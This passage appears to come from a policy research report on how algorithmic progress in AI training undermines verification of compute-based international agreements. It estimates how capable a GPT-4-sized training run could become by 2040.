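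Software gains make verification much harder if the agreement is meant to prevent a fixed capability. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. With 2023 methods, a GPT-4-level run takes 1.6% of them, so inspectors could tolerate gaps of up to 1% in the records. After a software gain of 2 OOMs, the run takes only 0.016%. After 5 OOMs, it takes 140 chip-hours, which no realistic accounting system would detect.

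Scher and Thiergart also discuss limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text to users, but too slow for the constant exchange of data needed to train one model across many groups. This works only if a single group is too small to do the training alone:

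| Software gain since GPT-4 | Time for 128 H100s to reach GPT-4 level |
|---|---|
| None | 12 years |
| 2 OOMs | 45 days |
| 5 OOMs | 65 minutes |

A limit on the size of runs is easier to maintain. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 700 million H100-hours whatever software it uses. Newer chips need fewer hours, though, and a developer who cheats could spread the work over many sites. A fixed limit also allows more capable models every year as software improves. With a software gain of 2 OOMs, a developer who stays just under 10^27 FLOP can match what 2023 methods would have done with 10^29. To prevent this, the countries involved would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on how fast software was improving. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

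Better software also makes cheating harder to recognise. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. LG's EXAONE matched GPT-4's test score with less than a hundredth of the compute, so this check would have flagged it. Inspectors would need access to the training records to tell whether a developer was efficient or had under-reported its compute.

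### What a GPT-4-sized run could achieve

A developer who used the full 2×10^25 FLOP in 2040 would pay about $1.2 million for the compute with the slow case's hardware gain, $350,000 in the central case and $88,000 in the fast case. If software has improved by k OOMs, the run would be equivalent to one using 2×10^(25+k) FLOP with 2023 methods.

Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt offers a rough rule for converting effective compute into ability, for AI systems that already match top human professionals. Each OOM of effective compute gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a gain in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. In a profession of 2 million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and the best person is nearly five above.

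Greenblatt based the rule partly on exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the law school admission test and by 0.5 on the SAT, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. On competitive programming and mathematics, each of OpenAI's first three reasoning models beat the one before by about one standard deviation, and at least one of those steps used ten times the compute. Other comparisons suggest larger gains. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, improved by perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM.

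The next table uses both Greenblatt's rule and the earlier estimate of 6 to 12 ECI points per OOM. For now, k comes from the projections for a fixed capability.

| | Software gain, k | Equivalent FLOP with 2023 methods | ECI score | Standard deviations above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 2.0 | 2×10^27 | 138 to 150 | 2.4 |
| Slow case, 2040 | 3.2 | 3×10^28 | 145 to 164 | 3.8 |
| Central case, 2040 | 5.0 | 2×10^30 | 156 to 186 | 6.0 |
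| Fast case, 2040 | 5.5 to 7.0 | 6×10^30 to 2×10^32 | 159 to 210 | 6.6 to 8.4 |

The row for 2026 looks too low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about half of GPT-4's compute and scores 150, the same as GPT-5. A GPT-4-sized run can therefore already produce a model at GPT-5's level, and by 2040 a run of that size should produce a considerably better one.

How much better the model would be is very uncertain. Greenblatt calls the rule speculative and also gives a version based on rank, in which each OOM improves a model's position among professionals 20-fold. Suppose GPT-4 started at the 75th percentile of a profession with 2 million members, and software improved by 5 OOMs. The new model would be about as good as the best professional from six Earths under the rank version, or from about 40,000 Earths under the standard-deviation version. Greenblatt thinks the rank version is too pessimistic beyond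 the human range, but there is no human data there to test either version.

Greenblatt's rule may also not apply to early progress from GPT-4, because it is meant for systems that match top professionals. GPT-4 did well on exams but couldn't do most professional jobs. The rule gives only one way to use the gain. Over 5 OOMs, part of the gain goes to running about 240 times as many copies, each three times as fast. A developer who needed only one copy could use more of the gain to improve its quality.

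### Why the software gain may differ at fixed compute

The values of k in the table are based on estimates of the least compute needed to reach GPT-4 level. The gain could be different for a run that keeps GPT-4's compute, for three reasons.

The most straightforward difference between the two runs is scale. In the central case, they differ by 5 OOMs of compute in 2040. If the advantage of new methods grew with compute as C^0.1, the larger run would gain an extra 0.5 OOM. Methods that help small models most, such as strict data filtering, would instead give the smaller run the larger gain. The compute floor also applies only to the smaller run. In the fast case, where progress reaches the floor by the end of 2031, the table could therefore greatly understate what a GPT-4-sized run achieves in 2040.

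Distillation could make the table too optimistic. A student model trained only to imitate its teacher can approach the teacher's ability but not exceed it, so any part of the 5 OOMs that comes from distillation stops helping once the student has caught up. If distillation accounts for 1 of the 5, a developer with no stronger teacher gets only 4. Far larger teachers will probably exist by 2040, so the limit will be high unless their owners refuse access. Reinforcement learning could take a student past its teacher, but that gain wouldn't come from distillation.

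The third difficulty is that old methods may be unable to match the new model with any amount of compute. Solving the old methods' scaling law, L(C) = aC^b + c, for the compute needed to reach a loss L gives:

effective compute = (a ÷ (L − c))^(1 ÷ −b)

With the exponent of −0.05 from the earlier example, each halving of the distance to the minimum loss c multiplies effective compute by about a million. If a new method reached c itself, effective compute would be infinite. Near that point, a small error in c can change the estimate of effective compute by many orders of magnitude.

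Test scores can have the same problem. Epoch AI and its co-authors think GPT-4o would have barely improved if OpenAI had spent o1's extra training compute on more pretraining. The software gain from reasoning training would be large but finite if far more pretraining could eventually have produced o1's scores, and undefined if it never could.

Even a finite value that is a valid extrapolation of the old curve can describe a run that nobody could carry out. Llama 3.1-405B used 15.6 trillion tokens for 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, training text should grow with the square root of compute, so a run of 2×10^30 FLOP would need about 3,600 trillion tokens. That is 15 times the 240 trillion that Mohri and colleagues assume for all of Common Crawl. A developer using 2023 methods would therefore run out of text long before matching the central case.

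For these reasons, effective compute is a reasonable measure over 2 or 3 OOMs and a poor one over 5 or more. Scores on a common set of tests are a better guide to what a GPT-4-sized run can do, provided the tests are hard enough and every model has the same tools. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools than without them, although its training compute is the same.

The value of the extra ability also depends on the job. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases and would gain little from a better model. Its owner would use the whole software gain to cut costs. In financial trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than an opponent can be worth a great deal, so developers there would keep spending the full budget.
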